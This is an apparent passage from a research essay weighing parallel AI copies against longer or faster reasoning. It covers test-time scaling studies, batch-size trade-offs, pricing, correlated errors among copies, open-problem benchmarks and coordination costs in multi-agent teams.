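In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck trained models to reason for a set length. They found that voting among several chains of reasoning almost always did worse than one longer chain with the same total number of tokens, although voting still raised some models' scores by more than 10%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for tasks that require carrying out many steps correctly. It compares letting Google's Gemma3 12B write out its reasoning with taking a vote among enough of the model's quick answers to use the same number of tokens. Voting helped only slightly, much less than reasoning did.

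The pattern also appears in work with images. In *UniT* (2026), a model that repeatedly refined its image kept improving it up to the tenth version, whereas making more independent images and choosing the best stopped helping after a few. The comparison did not count the work of choosing and checking the images. The independent images still took less time to produce, because the model could make them all at once.

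### When longer thinking hurts

Lengthening a single chain of reasoning doesn't always improve the answer, so a laboratory may have reason to run a second copy on a hard question. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) inserted the word "Wait" whenever a small model was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue. On GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters normally used 385 tokens and got 82.2% right. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens but fell to 70.3% at 15,980.

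The same budget of 16,000 tokens is enough for about forty chains of normal length, and a vote among parallel chains using that budget raised accuracy to about 92%. Ghosal and colleagues explain the decline in accuracy with longer reasoning by showing that the model's answers varied more the longer it had to continue. A little variety let it escape some early mistakes, but a lot led it away from answers it had already got right.

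Other experiments suggest that long chains of reasoning often contain wasted thinking. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that starting several chains and taking a vote among only the first few to finish beat a vote among all of them. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that choosing well among many quick answers beat giving a single answer after full reasoning, and took much less time. But better software may prevent some of the harm from long chains. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) proposes making long reasoning more stable by keeping only a changing selection of the model's past thoughts in its working memory.

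The newest comparison, *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses stronger models. It tested five low-priced models on 350 tasks. One attempt at a maths or programming problem could use up to 131,072 tokens, 32 times the limit in Sharma and Chopra's experiment. On maths, making three attempts and letting the model choose among them raised the average score by 4 points. Having a model criticise and revise its answer raised it by 0.8 points, though only two of the models could do this. Both methods could use up to four times the normal budget, but the models did not always use all of it, and revision usually used less than making three attempts.

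| Test and model | Length of one attempt | Longer or revised chain | Parallel attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B | up to 4,096 tokens | 76.7% | 30.0% | Sharma and Chopra |
| GPQA Diamond, Kimi-K2 | up to 4,096 tokens | 74.8% | 73.7% | Sharma and Chopra |
| GSM-8K, model with 1.5 billion parameters | about 385 tokens | 70.3% | about 92% | Ghosal and colleagues |
| Competition maths, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | up to 131,072 tokens | 80.0% | 86.7% | Yang and colleagues |

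These results are consistent with each other if a problem needs a chain of reasoning of a certain length, and copies become useful once each of them can complete it. Competition problems can easily take more than 4,096 tokens. An independent attempt that runs out of tokens may contribute no answer to the vote, whereas a revision can continue from where the last attempt stopped. This may explain part of the large gap in the first row. School maths problems need only a few hundred tokens, so a model that has finished one gains more from a fresh attempt than from continuing. Mirtaheri and colleagues saw a similar change within one task. Large models needed about a thousand tokens before they did better than guessing, and once chains were long enough, adding chains was more efficient than lengthening them.

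The explanation is still tentative because the experiments also differ in their models and in how they lengthen a chain. Parallel attempts also have a limit. Once the easy problems are solved, solving each further one this way often takes exponentially more compute, according to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026).

The results also depend on how easily someone can recognise a good answer. In programming, Yang and colleagues had each model write two programs and keep the one that passed more of the published examples. This raised the average score by 6.2 points and never turned a success into a failure. When each model instead wrote three programs and judged them itself, the score fell by 8.6 points, mostly because the model often failed to return a usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have turned the loss into a gain of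 3.6 points.

Neither approach helped on average with tasks in simulated apps, where a wrong action can be hard to undo. When DeepSeek's model stopped every two turns to review its own work, the number of tasks it completed fell from 78 to 55 out of 160. The parallel method let the models compare several plans but carry out only one, and some models often failed before that step. The parallel results therefore provide little evidence about what several working agents could achieve.

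In maths, a better model beat both methods. Claude Opus 5.5 got 95% right with one attempt per problem, at a cost of about 10 cents each. DeepSeek's model got 86.7% right with three attempts and a judge, at about 18 cents a problem, or 9 cents at its off-peak price.

### Trading examples for steps

AI developers have measured the tradeoff between parallel and sequential work in training neural networks. In each training step, the machines process a batch of examples, compute a change to the model from each one, and apply the average change. They can split the batch, but they can't begin the next step until they have the updated model. A larger batch gives a more reliable average, so training takes fewer steps. It also takes more examples in total, because many examples in a large batch lead to much the same change.

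In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues described this trade-off with an equation:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of training steps a model needs to reach a given level of performance, and E is the number of examples it processes in those steps. S_min is the number of steps needed even with enormous batches, and E_min is the number of examples needed with very small ones. The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min. Training at this size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

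Suppose a model needs at least 1,000 steps and at least a million examples. Its critical batch size is then 1,000. Each row of the table halves the number of steps in the row above:

| Steps | Examples per step | Total examples | Increase in total examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 100 | 1.10 million | |
| 5,500 | 222 | 1.22 million | 11% |
| 2,750 | 571 | 1.57 million | 29% |
| 1,375 | 2,667 | 3.67 million | 133% |

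Halving the number of training steps once adds little work, but the third halving more than doubles the work. A fourth is impossible however much work is added, because it would take training below the minimum of 1,000 steps.

How much a hundredfold increase in machines speeds up training depends on how many machines the laboratory already has. A laboratory that starts in the first row and acquires one hundred times as many machines can process 10,000 examples per step. It will finish in 1,100 steps, a tenth as many as before, but will process ten times as many examples in total. If it had started with only 10 examples per step, the same increase would have made training about 50 times faster.

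McCandlish and colleagues also suggested a way to estimate the critical batch size with little computation, based on how much individual examples differ in the updates they produce. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found this method unreliable. They took copies of two open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. They trained each copy a little further with various batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did no noticeable harm. The older method had underestimated this size by several orders of magnitude. The size they measured is slightly different from the quantity in the equation, which has no sharp threshold.

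The useful batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents, with a similar pattern in both models. Extra machines can therefore do little to speed up early training, perhaps because an untrained model learns the same thing from almost any example. Merrill and colleagues used this finding to train the smaller model on small batches first and larger ones later. The model reached a slightly better result than the original in 43% fewer steps.

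Training on more text lets a laboratory use more machines at once, but the number of machines grows more slowly than the amount of text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a 2024 estimate that the critical batch size grows in proportion to the amount of training text raised to the power 0.47. With one hundred times as much text, a laboratory could use batches about nine times as large, but would still need about 11 times as many sequential steps.

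These figures describe work that is unusually easy to combine. The machines all do the same calculation and average their results after every step, which researchers can't do with their ideas. A laboratory therefore can't use these figures to predict how one hundred copies would do in chemistry.

### The price of a faster copy

A language model can get through a long chain of steps sooner only by producing each token faster. Extra chips help only up to a point, because some delays remain however many chips there are. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Nvidia's older A100 chip takes about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication. A model with 200 of these in sequence could write at most about 1,100 tokens a second on such chips, unless it used a method such as speculative decoding to produce several tokens at once.

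Models in commercial use are much slower than that. The developer blog Build Fast with AI put the standard speed of Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model Anthropic has since replaced, at roughly 61 tokens a second. The full 2.5-fold gain of Anthropic's fast mode would raise that to about 150. The fast setting uses more compute for each request, according to *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, a product page from the reseller Vercel.

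The price of that speed fell during 2026. Anthropic charged 150 dollars per million output tokens for the fast versions of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 50 dollars for Opus 4.8, and 40 dollars for Opus 5.5.

One fast copy of Opus 5.5 works 2.5 times as fast as a standard copy and costs as much as five. Running five times as many standard copies would multiply research progress by 5 to the power λ, the parallel exponent, which equals 2.5 when λ is about 0.57. A laboratory would therefore get more progress for its money from speed if λ is lower than that, and from more copies if λ is higher. At the launch price of fifteen standard copies, the break-even value was about 0.34. Davidson and Houlden use a value of 0.6, which slightly favors more copies at the current price.

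This calculation assumes that the agents spend all their time writing. An agent that spends half its time waiting for tests would work only 1.43 times as fast in fast mode, though it would also use fewer of the expensive tokens per hour. The break-even value would then be about 0.34, even at the current price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that Anthropic recommended fast mode for work such as live debugging, and standard mode for long runs in which agents work on their own. One company's price list is weak evidence for a market rate, and the sudden fall in the premium suggests that such a rate would not be stable.

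### A test for a single field

Trammell's proposed experiment varies only the number of agents. To find out how far copies can replace speed in a given field, researchers would also have to vary the length of each agent's chain of reasoning. Mirtaheri and colleagues did this for their puzzles, and the same design would work for real problems in a field such as software engineering. Researchers could test every combination of 1, 10 or 100 agents with 1, 10 or 100 hours of work per agent.

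Three of the nine combinations use the same total of 100 agent-hours: one agent for 100 hours, ten agents for 10 hours, and one hundred agents for one hour. If all three solve the same share of the problems, copies are a perfect substitute for longer thinking in that field. If one hundred agents solve no more in an hour than ten do, the remaining problems probably need more steps in sequence, or an idea that these agents don't have. Giving the agents more time would help distinguish these explanations, because they should then solve some of the problems if those problems only need more steps.

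The agents would need to share results as they work, since isolated chains can fail even at problems that a group could divide. They would also need to stay coherent for 100 hours, or the test would measure the kind of decline that Ghosal and colleagues found. The work of choosing the final answer should count toward each group's budget. Liu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks treat inherently serial problems as a separate category, which would show whether a model's gains come from longer chains or from more of them.

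A laboratory could also compare speed and copies directly at current prices, because Anthropic sells the same model at two speeds. The laboratory could give one fast copy and a team of five standard copies the same problems, budget and deadline, then count how many problems each side solves.

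## Evidence on whether copies repeat one another

Copies of a model all have the same training, unlike a hundred people, who would each bring a different education to a problem. The copies' answers can still differ, because a language model picks each token partly at random, and a different word early on can lead to a different argument. But every answer draws on the same knowledge and habits, so copies may try the same approaches and make the same mistakes.

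When copies work on unrelated tasks, their tendency to repeat one another hardly changes how much work they finish, though if one copy misunderstands a technical term in a manual, the rest probably will too. Repetition matters more when many copies work on the same hard problem, which most of the evidence covers, or when they choose what a whole field should try next.

### Counting successes and counting judges

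Suppose one success is enough, and each of N copies has the same chance p of solving a problem, independently of the others. Then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 0.01 and N at 100, the chance is 63%, the figure given earlier for one hundred copies of a mathematician. The formula is useful only if someone can recognise a success. It also needs the chance for the particular problem, because using an average over many problems makes the answer much too high. Suppose a copy has a 10% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and a 0.1% chance for each problem in the other half. The average is about 5%, from which the formula predicts that one hundred copies will solve 99% of the set. They will actually solve about 55%, including nearly all the easier problems and a tenth of the harder ones.

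When nobody can tell which answer is right, the group has to vote or take an average. How much it gains from its size then depends on whether its members make the same mistakes:

effective number of judges = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies. It is 0 if one copy's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 if all the copies are wrong on the same questions. At a ρ of 0.3, one hundred copies are equivalent to about three independent judges. A million copies would add little, because the equivalent number of independent judges can't exceed 1/ρ.

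The formula follows from the variance in the share of correct votes, which is p(1 − p)/N when N independent voters are each right with probability p. A correlation of ρ between voters multiplies this variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ (*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, 2026). Dividing N by the same factor gives the number of independent voters whose result would have the same variance.

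Copies that vote can consistently reach the same wrong answer. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a very large group votes wrongly on exactly the questions that a single member is more likely to get wrong than right. Suppose a copy has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 70% of questions, and a 20% chance on the rest. One copy gets 69% right, and one hundred copies that vote get 70%. If someone could recognise the right answer whenever a copy produced it, the same hundred copies would get almost 100%, because some of them would find it even on the hard questions.

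### Many tries and a reliable checker

Software engineers often have such a checker, since they can run a program's tests. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had an open model from DeepSeek try 250 times to fix each of 300 real bugs in published software. The model fixed 15.9% of them with a single attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

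If every attempt had a 15.9% chance of fixing any given fault, ten attempts would have fixed 82% of the faults. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why progress is much slower. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But some problems have a tiny chance of success per attempt, and these soon make up most of the problems still unsolved.

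*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalysed the 250 attempts and found that the share of faults left unsolved falls roughly as the number of attempts to the power −0.12. Ten times as many attempts would solve only about a quarter of the remaining faults, and solving half of them would take about 320 times as many. For a different model on a set of short programming exercises, the exponent was −0.34, so about eight times as many attempts would halve the remainder. *More Bang for the Buck* recommends moving on to other problems instead of trying each one until it is solved. A laboratory with many open problems could spread its copies over them, but that won't help if it needs one particular answer.

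Extra attempts helped some weak models but not others. When Brown and colleagues gave Gemma-2B, a small Google model, 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, the share it solved rose from 0.02% to 7.1%. The Pythia models, which may have seen less code in training, solved none with the same number of attempts.

### Where voting stops helping

Most of the gain disappears without a checker. Brown and colleagues also had Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, answer maths problems. At least one answer was right on 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and on 98.4% with 10,000. But over the same range, methods for choosing an answer without knowing the solution, such as taking the most common one, improved at best from 40.5% to 41.4%.

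The gap is smaller for a stronger model, but it remains. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 50 contest problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. A vote among eight attempts scored 39.3 on average over 21 runs and 42 in the best run. The contest's organisers posted an analysis that put the score at about 45.5 if one right answer among 20 attempts was enough, and at about 49 for 100 attempts. Some of the difference comes from having more attempts, but Nitarach attributes the gap to right answers that lost the vote to a more common wrong one.

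Adding more attempts to a vote can lower the score when they share the same hardware. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31 with eight attempts per problem but 26 with 32 attempts. All the attempts ran on one chip within a five-hour limit, so each of the 32 had less computing time.

Using different models instead of copies doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among fifteen models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When several models were wrong on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is weak evidence that the group knew the answers, because if fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right about 99% of the time. Lucky guesses may also explain some of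 Llama's 98.4%, since it had 10,000 tries at each answer.

When copies nearly always agree, repeated runs add almost nothing. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude voted on behalf of many people, five times for each. It gave the same vote all five times for more than 99% of them, and using five runs instead of one did not measurably change the errors. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), taking a vote among the answers to three identical requests about legal documents changed accuracy by −0.40 to +0.41 percentage points across four models.

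Agreement among repeated answers does not show that they are correct. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) points out that the answers may agree because the model reliably solves the question or because it reliably makes the same mistake.

### How alike the errors are

The most direct measurement of ρ for copies comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026). It analysed 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how much coffee the participants at a conference drink. The errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Thirty copies were therefore equivalent to 1.1 independent judges, and a hundred would be equivalent to about the same number.

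Averaging the answers of thirty copies typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the copies' errors on each question had been independent and as likely to be too high as too low, averaging would have reduced the error by at least 74%.

The copies did not influence one another, and their answers to any one question varied independently, but around the same wrong value. If the true number is a million and a model's answers centre on ten million, averaging thirty of them gives a result reliably close to ten million. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested small models with extended reasoning switched off, so copies of the strongest current models may behave differently.

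Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a lower correlation of 0.39 among nine well-known models from seven developers. The models' main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Group | Task | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one model | Rough estimates | 1.1 |
| 30 answers from different models | Rough estimates | 1.65 |
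| 9 different models | Judging short texts | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| 10 people | Judging short texts | 4.0 to 5.8 |

On Kohli's main task, the nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of questions.

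The comparison with people is less fair than the table suggests. Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of 100 human judges chose, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct. The result still supports the idea that differences between people are useful, but it doesn't measure how useful they are in research.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares a much broader range of models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, including to people. More worryingly, accurate models had more similar errors than inaccurate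 ones, even when different companies had built them. If that continues, replacing copies with a mixture of the best available models will add less variety over time.

Research needs ideas as well as right answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give very similar responses to open-ended requests, whether one model answers repeatedly or different models answer. In its best-known example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into only two clusters.

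Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed the responses and found no support for the two clusters in any of their analyses. They also object that *Artificial Hivemind* compared responses to one request with responses to unrelated requests, because any two metaphors about time will look similar when compared with a recipe. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they do not claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real. The evidence that copies share errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that they share ideas.

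### Repeated attempts at open problems

A test on unsolved mathematics comes closer to research. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or liked, all open in August 2026. Bloom chose conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that software could check it.

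Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra try again many times, under less uniform conditions.

| | One attempt each | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures resolved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Budget per attempt | 300 dollars | Varied, often larger |
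| Agent's set-up | Fixed | Varied |
| Total cost | About 20,000 dollars | Over 220,000 dollars |
| Cost per conjecture resolved | About 10,000 dollars | About 44,000 dollars |

Astra resolved two and a half times as many conjectures with eleven times the money, but it needed longer attempts as well as more of them. Every resolution of the three additional conjectures cost more than 300 dollars, so repeating the original test under the same limit would not have resolved any of them.

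A pricing error in the original test makes this clearer. Adamczewski and Bloom charged Astra at the lower prices of an older model, so its failed attempts really cost 545 to 572 dollars each, and the whole run probably cost nearer 37,000 dollars than 20,000. With the extra budget, Astra also disproved a third conjecture for 405 dollars, but they excluded this result from the score. On a fourth conjecture, one attempt out of three succeeded, at 363 dollars. The attempt in the original run had failed despite having enough money, so another attempt did help here, although the agent's set-up may have been different. The fifth took 617 dollars, more than any attempt in the original run had spent.

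The successes were also concentrated on a few conjectures. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts at it and another in all four, while 172 attempts at 56 others all failed. If its 14 successes had been spread randomly across the attempts, they would have covered about 13 conjectures instead of five. Two runs of an older model, GPT-5 Pro, on a different set of 48 hard problems showed the same pattern. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, each run solved six problems, but four were the same, so together they solved only eight. Two random selections of six would usually have had at most one problem in common.

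Copies that solve the same problem can use different arguments. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that Astra's six disproofs of one conjecture contained three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of another also contained three. The two disproofs of a third were essentially the same. Once one copy has a proof, though, the others' proofs add much less.

Three failed attempts are weak evidence that a conjecture is out of reach. A copy with a 20% chance of resolving it on each attempt would fail all three about half the time, so more copies might still resolve some of the rest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026. OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month solved many of them at once. The count doesn't show whether this took better models, more attempts or both.

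The strict checking can also miss correct arguments, because a model may find one and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI disproof of an Erdős conjecture, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

### Making copies differ

The easiest way to make copies' answers more varied is to increase the randomness with which the model picks its words. When Fortuna and Bertalanič did this with four models, the spread of the copies' estimates grew more than fourfold, but the estimates still centred on the wrong value, and the error of a team of ten changed by about 1% at most.

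A laboratory can also give each copy a different prompt. Nitarach told some copies to try small cases first, others to work backwards from the goal, and others to classify the problem before solving it. These mixed teams scored between 38 and 40, about the same as the 39.3 scored by copies that all used the original prompt. The alternative strategies did worse than the original when every copy used them, so any added variety came with weaker attempts. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, voting over varied prompts raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points on one set of 30 items. On another 93 items, it lowered one model's accuracy by a point and raised another's by about a third of a point.

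In Fortuna and Bertalanič's test, teams of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixed teams they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

All these experiments pooled the answers by voting or averaging, so a copy that took a poor approach could make the group's answer worse. If a checker can identify correct answers, a copy that takes a poor approach wastes only its own compute, and variety should help much more. Suppose only one of ten starting points can lead to a proof, and a copy that starts there has a 5% chance of finding it. If all one hundred copies start from the same point, and that point is no likelier than the others to be the right one, their chance of success is about 10%. Assigning ten copies to each starting point raises it to about 40%. With a thousand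 copies, the chance is about 10% if they all start from the same point and 99% if they are divided equally.

If the copies' favourite were right 60% of the time, one hundred copies would have a 60% chance of success if they all chose it and a 40% chance if they spread out. A thousand copies would still do better to spread out. The more copies a laboratory has, the more it gains from making them differ.

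Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raises the measured variety of a model's responses, so copies can follow an instruction to try a different starting point. Giving copies different tools could have a similar effect, for instance if some searched for a counterexample by computer while others attempted a proof. Comparing varied and identical prompts at equal cost, in a test like the Erdős one, could show whether the added variety leads to more solved problems.

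Different training could change what the copies know as well as where they start. Trammell, who doubted that a hundred Einsteins would beat Einstein and Bohr, argues that copies of Claude Fable 5 would have highly correlated biases even if each were as clever as Einstein. He calls the lack of variety in today's AI teams a severe limitation but does not expect it to last. Artificial neural networks are much easier to change than brains, so he expects that developers who train copies further in different directions, or let them keep learning from different work, will eventually have teams more varied than any human one.

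This is a forecast, and the finding that the most accurate models make the most similar errors gives some reason to doubt it. But the developers of those models were presumably trying to make them accurate, not different. A laboratory that wanted variety would also have to give up part of an advantage copies have over people, which is that they can combine what they have learned by averaging it, because averaging makes them alike again. To stay different, they would have to learn separately and then share their findings more slowly, as people do.

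## Evidence on what it costs copies to work together

Copies that have learned different things have to tell one another what they know. Coordination overhead is the effort spent dividing a job, communicating and merging the results, rather than doing the job itself. It is almost zero when a hundred copies translate a hundred unrelated manuals, but it may be large when they work together on a single hard problem or one large product, such as a computer program. Most of the evidence comes from shared work like this.

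### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The existing staff have to stop and train the newcomers, someone has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to talk to. Planners who count in man-months assume that ten people can do in one month what one person can do in ten. Brooks thought this was true only of work that needs no communication.

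A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs and one hundred make 4,950, so a team that grows tenfold has 110 times as many pairs. Suppose everyone on a team has a 40-hour week and must spend some of it with each colleague. The table shows the team's remaining work, measured in people who never have to talk to anyone:

| People | Pairs | Work done, at 30 minutes per colleague | Work done, at 3 minutes per colleague |
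|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 780 | 20.5 | 38 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 1 | 72 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0 | 88 |
| 400 | 79,800 | 0 | 200 |
| 800 | 319,600 | 0 | 1 |

If each person spends 30 minutes communicating with each colleague, the team's output peaks at about 40 people. If they communicate ten times faster, it peaks at about 400 people, but still falls beyond that.

Large organisations avoid this because most of their members never need to talk to one another. If one head deals with nine leaders, and each leader deals with ten workers, these hundred people need 99 regular links instead of 4,950. At half an hour per link, talking takes up about 2.5% of their time. But a worker's discovery may have to pass through three other people to reach a worker who needs it, and any of them may leave out the important detail.

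### Output per head in open-source teams

Open-source projects keep a public record of every change to their code, so researchers can compare a team's output with its size. They have reached opposite conclusions about how output changes as a team grows.

Didier Sornette and colleagues reported in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (2014) that output grows faster than team size. Their subtitle includes "1 + 1 = 2.5", which implies that a team twice as large would produce two and a half times as much. If every doubling had this effect, a hundred times as many people would produce about 440 times as much.

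In 2016 Scholtes and colleagues found that output per person fell on average as software teams grew. Psychologists call this decline the Ringelmann effect, after a French engineer who measured how hard people pulled on a rope, alone and in groups. According to *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), a follow-up in the dispute over this finding, the data covered 58 projects, over 30,000 developers and 580,000 recorded changes. According to *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), Scholtes and colleagues looked for the cause by mapping which developers had edited code written by which others. A dense map means that people often had to understand and revise one another's work, and the results suggested that growing effort spent on coordination was one reason for the decline.

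*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) reviews other studies, which don't settle the matter. One found faster-than-proportional growth in projects with fewer than 20 contributors. A second found that larger projects were more efficient if they used the programming languages Java or Visual Basic, but less efficient if they used PL/I. A third found that teams are more productive when a few developers do most of the work and the rest contribute occasionally.

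None of these results comes from assigning people to teams at random. A popular project attracts volunteers and also has more work to do, so output can rise with team size even if the newcomers do not cause the increase. Output per person can also fall without anyone slowing down. If five developers each make 100 changes a month, and 95 volunteers join who make one change each, the average falls from 100 to about six. Equally able copies would avoid this kind of decline.

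### Work that divides and work that does not

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the simplest teams, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their answers. In others, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results, or the agents debated one another, or both. The main comparison used teams of up to four agents.

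| Type of work | Solved by one agent | Solved by a team with a coordinator | Solved by a team of separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing companies' finances | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Technical jobs on a computer's command line | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

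The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One agent could read the news and regulations while another read the company's official filings and a third studied its operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent needed three steps to look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the stock of materials, though the recipe took no time to find and every agent could already see the materials. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the others used up the budget discussing it.

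Debating teams did slightly better than a single agent at office tasks and web searches. Across all six kinds of work and all the team designs, teams did 0.3% worse on average than a single agent.

Each team had the same total budget as the single agent, so an agent in a team of four could do only about a quarter as much thinking. The experiment therefore tests whether a laboratory should split one agent's work among several. A laboratory that runs one hundred copies gives each a full budget, which might eliminate some of the losses in the table. But if a task has three steps that each depend on the one before, the copies would still have to complete them in order.

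Teams that communicated through a coordinator or a debate made about 23% fewer factual errors than single agents, while agents that worked separately made about 5% more. The most reliable finding was that teams tended to help less, or even do harm, once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. A better model makes fewer mistakes for its teammates to catch, but the team still has to coordinate. So teams may become less useful for a given kind of work as models improve, though people will probably also give better models harder work.

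The number of turns a team took depended on its design as well as its size. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, three separate agents took 11.4, and three debating agents took 26.1. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to these averages in which the number of turns grows roughly as the team's size to the power 1.7. It predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, but it is a poor guide to what ten well-organised agents would need because it combines different designs. In a smaller test of teams with up to nine members, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

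### The cost of keeping everyone informed

Coordinating agents quickly becomes more work as their number grows if each has to follow everything the others do. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had between one and eight copies of a model discuss a question for three rounds. Each copy's prompt gave it its own personality and expertise, and each copy read the entire discussion before adding to it. The first copy then gave the group's answer.

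A lone copy makes three contributions and rereads earlier ones three times in all. Eight copies make 24 contributions and read earlier ones 276 times. One hundred copies would read earlier ones 44,850 times. The number of tokens therefore grows roughly with the square of the team's size, because each contribution requires reading every earlier one.

Small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, got worse as more copies joined. Models with about 70 billion parameters often improved at first and then declined. Li and colleagues tested whether longer discussions alone caused the declines by adding filler text so that every team had the same amount to read. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B then answered 61% of algebra questions correctly with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight.

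Each of these scores comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the team of four and the team of eight differ by only four answers out of 51. Other declines were larger. On logical reasoning, eight copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B got 14 fewer answers right out of 51 than one copy did. On competition maths, a single model reasoning step by step did much better than a team that passed an unfinished argument from one speaker to the next.

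These declines may not occur if agents communicate less. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Qian and colleagues, who let information pass only between neighbouring agents in a network. As the network grew to hundreds or thousands of agents, performance rose and then levelled off. One hundred copies in such a network might achieve little more than fifty, but would not make the result worse.

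*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) applied Brooks's idea to teams of one to 32 agents that built web applications. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose. The paper treats eight as the most efficient size, but an agent may also use fewer tokens because it has less to do. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, and this test did not measure whether larger teams built better applications or finished sooner.

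Brooks's own remedy was to organise programmers like a surgical team, in which one person does the critical work and specialists support them. Wu and colleagues built an AI version of this. A coordinator divided the job and merged the results, and specialists spoke to each other directly only if their parts depended on one another. The number of links then grows in proportion to the number of agents, instead of with its square. On five web applications, the team did only slightly better than Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, delivering 85.7% of the required functions on average compared with 82.0%. It used about as many tokens and took 34% longer.

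### Copies that withheld information

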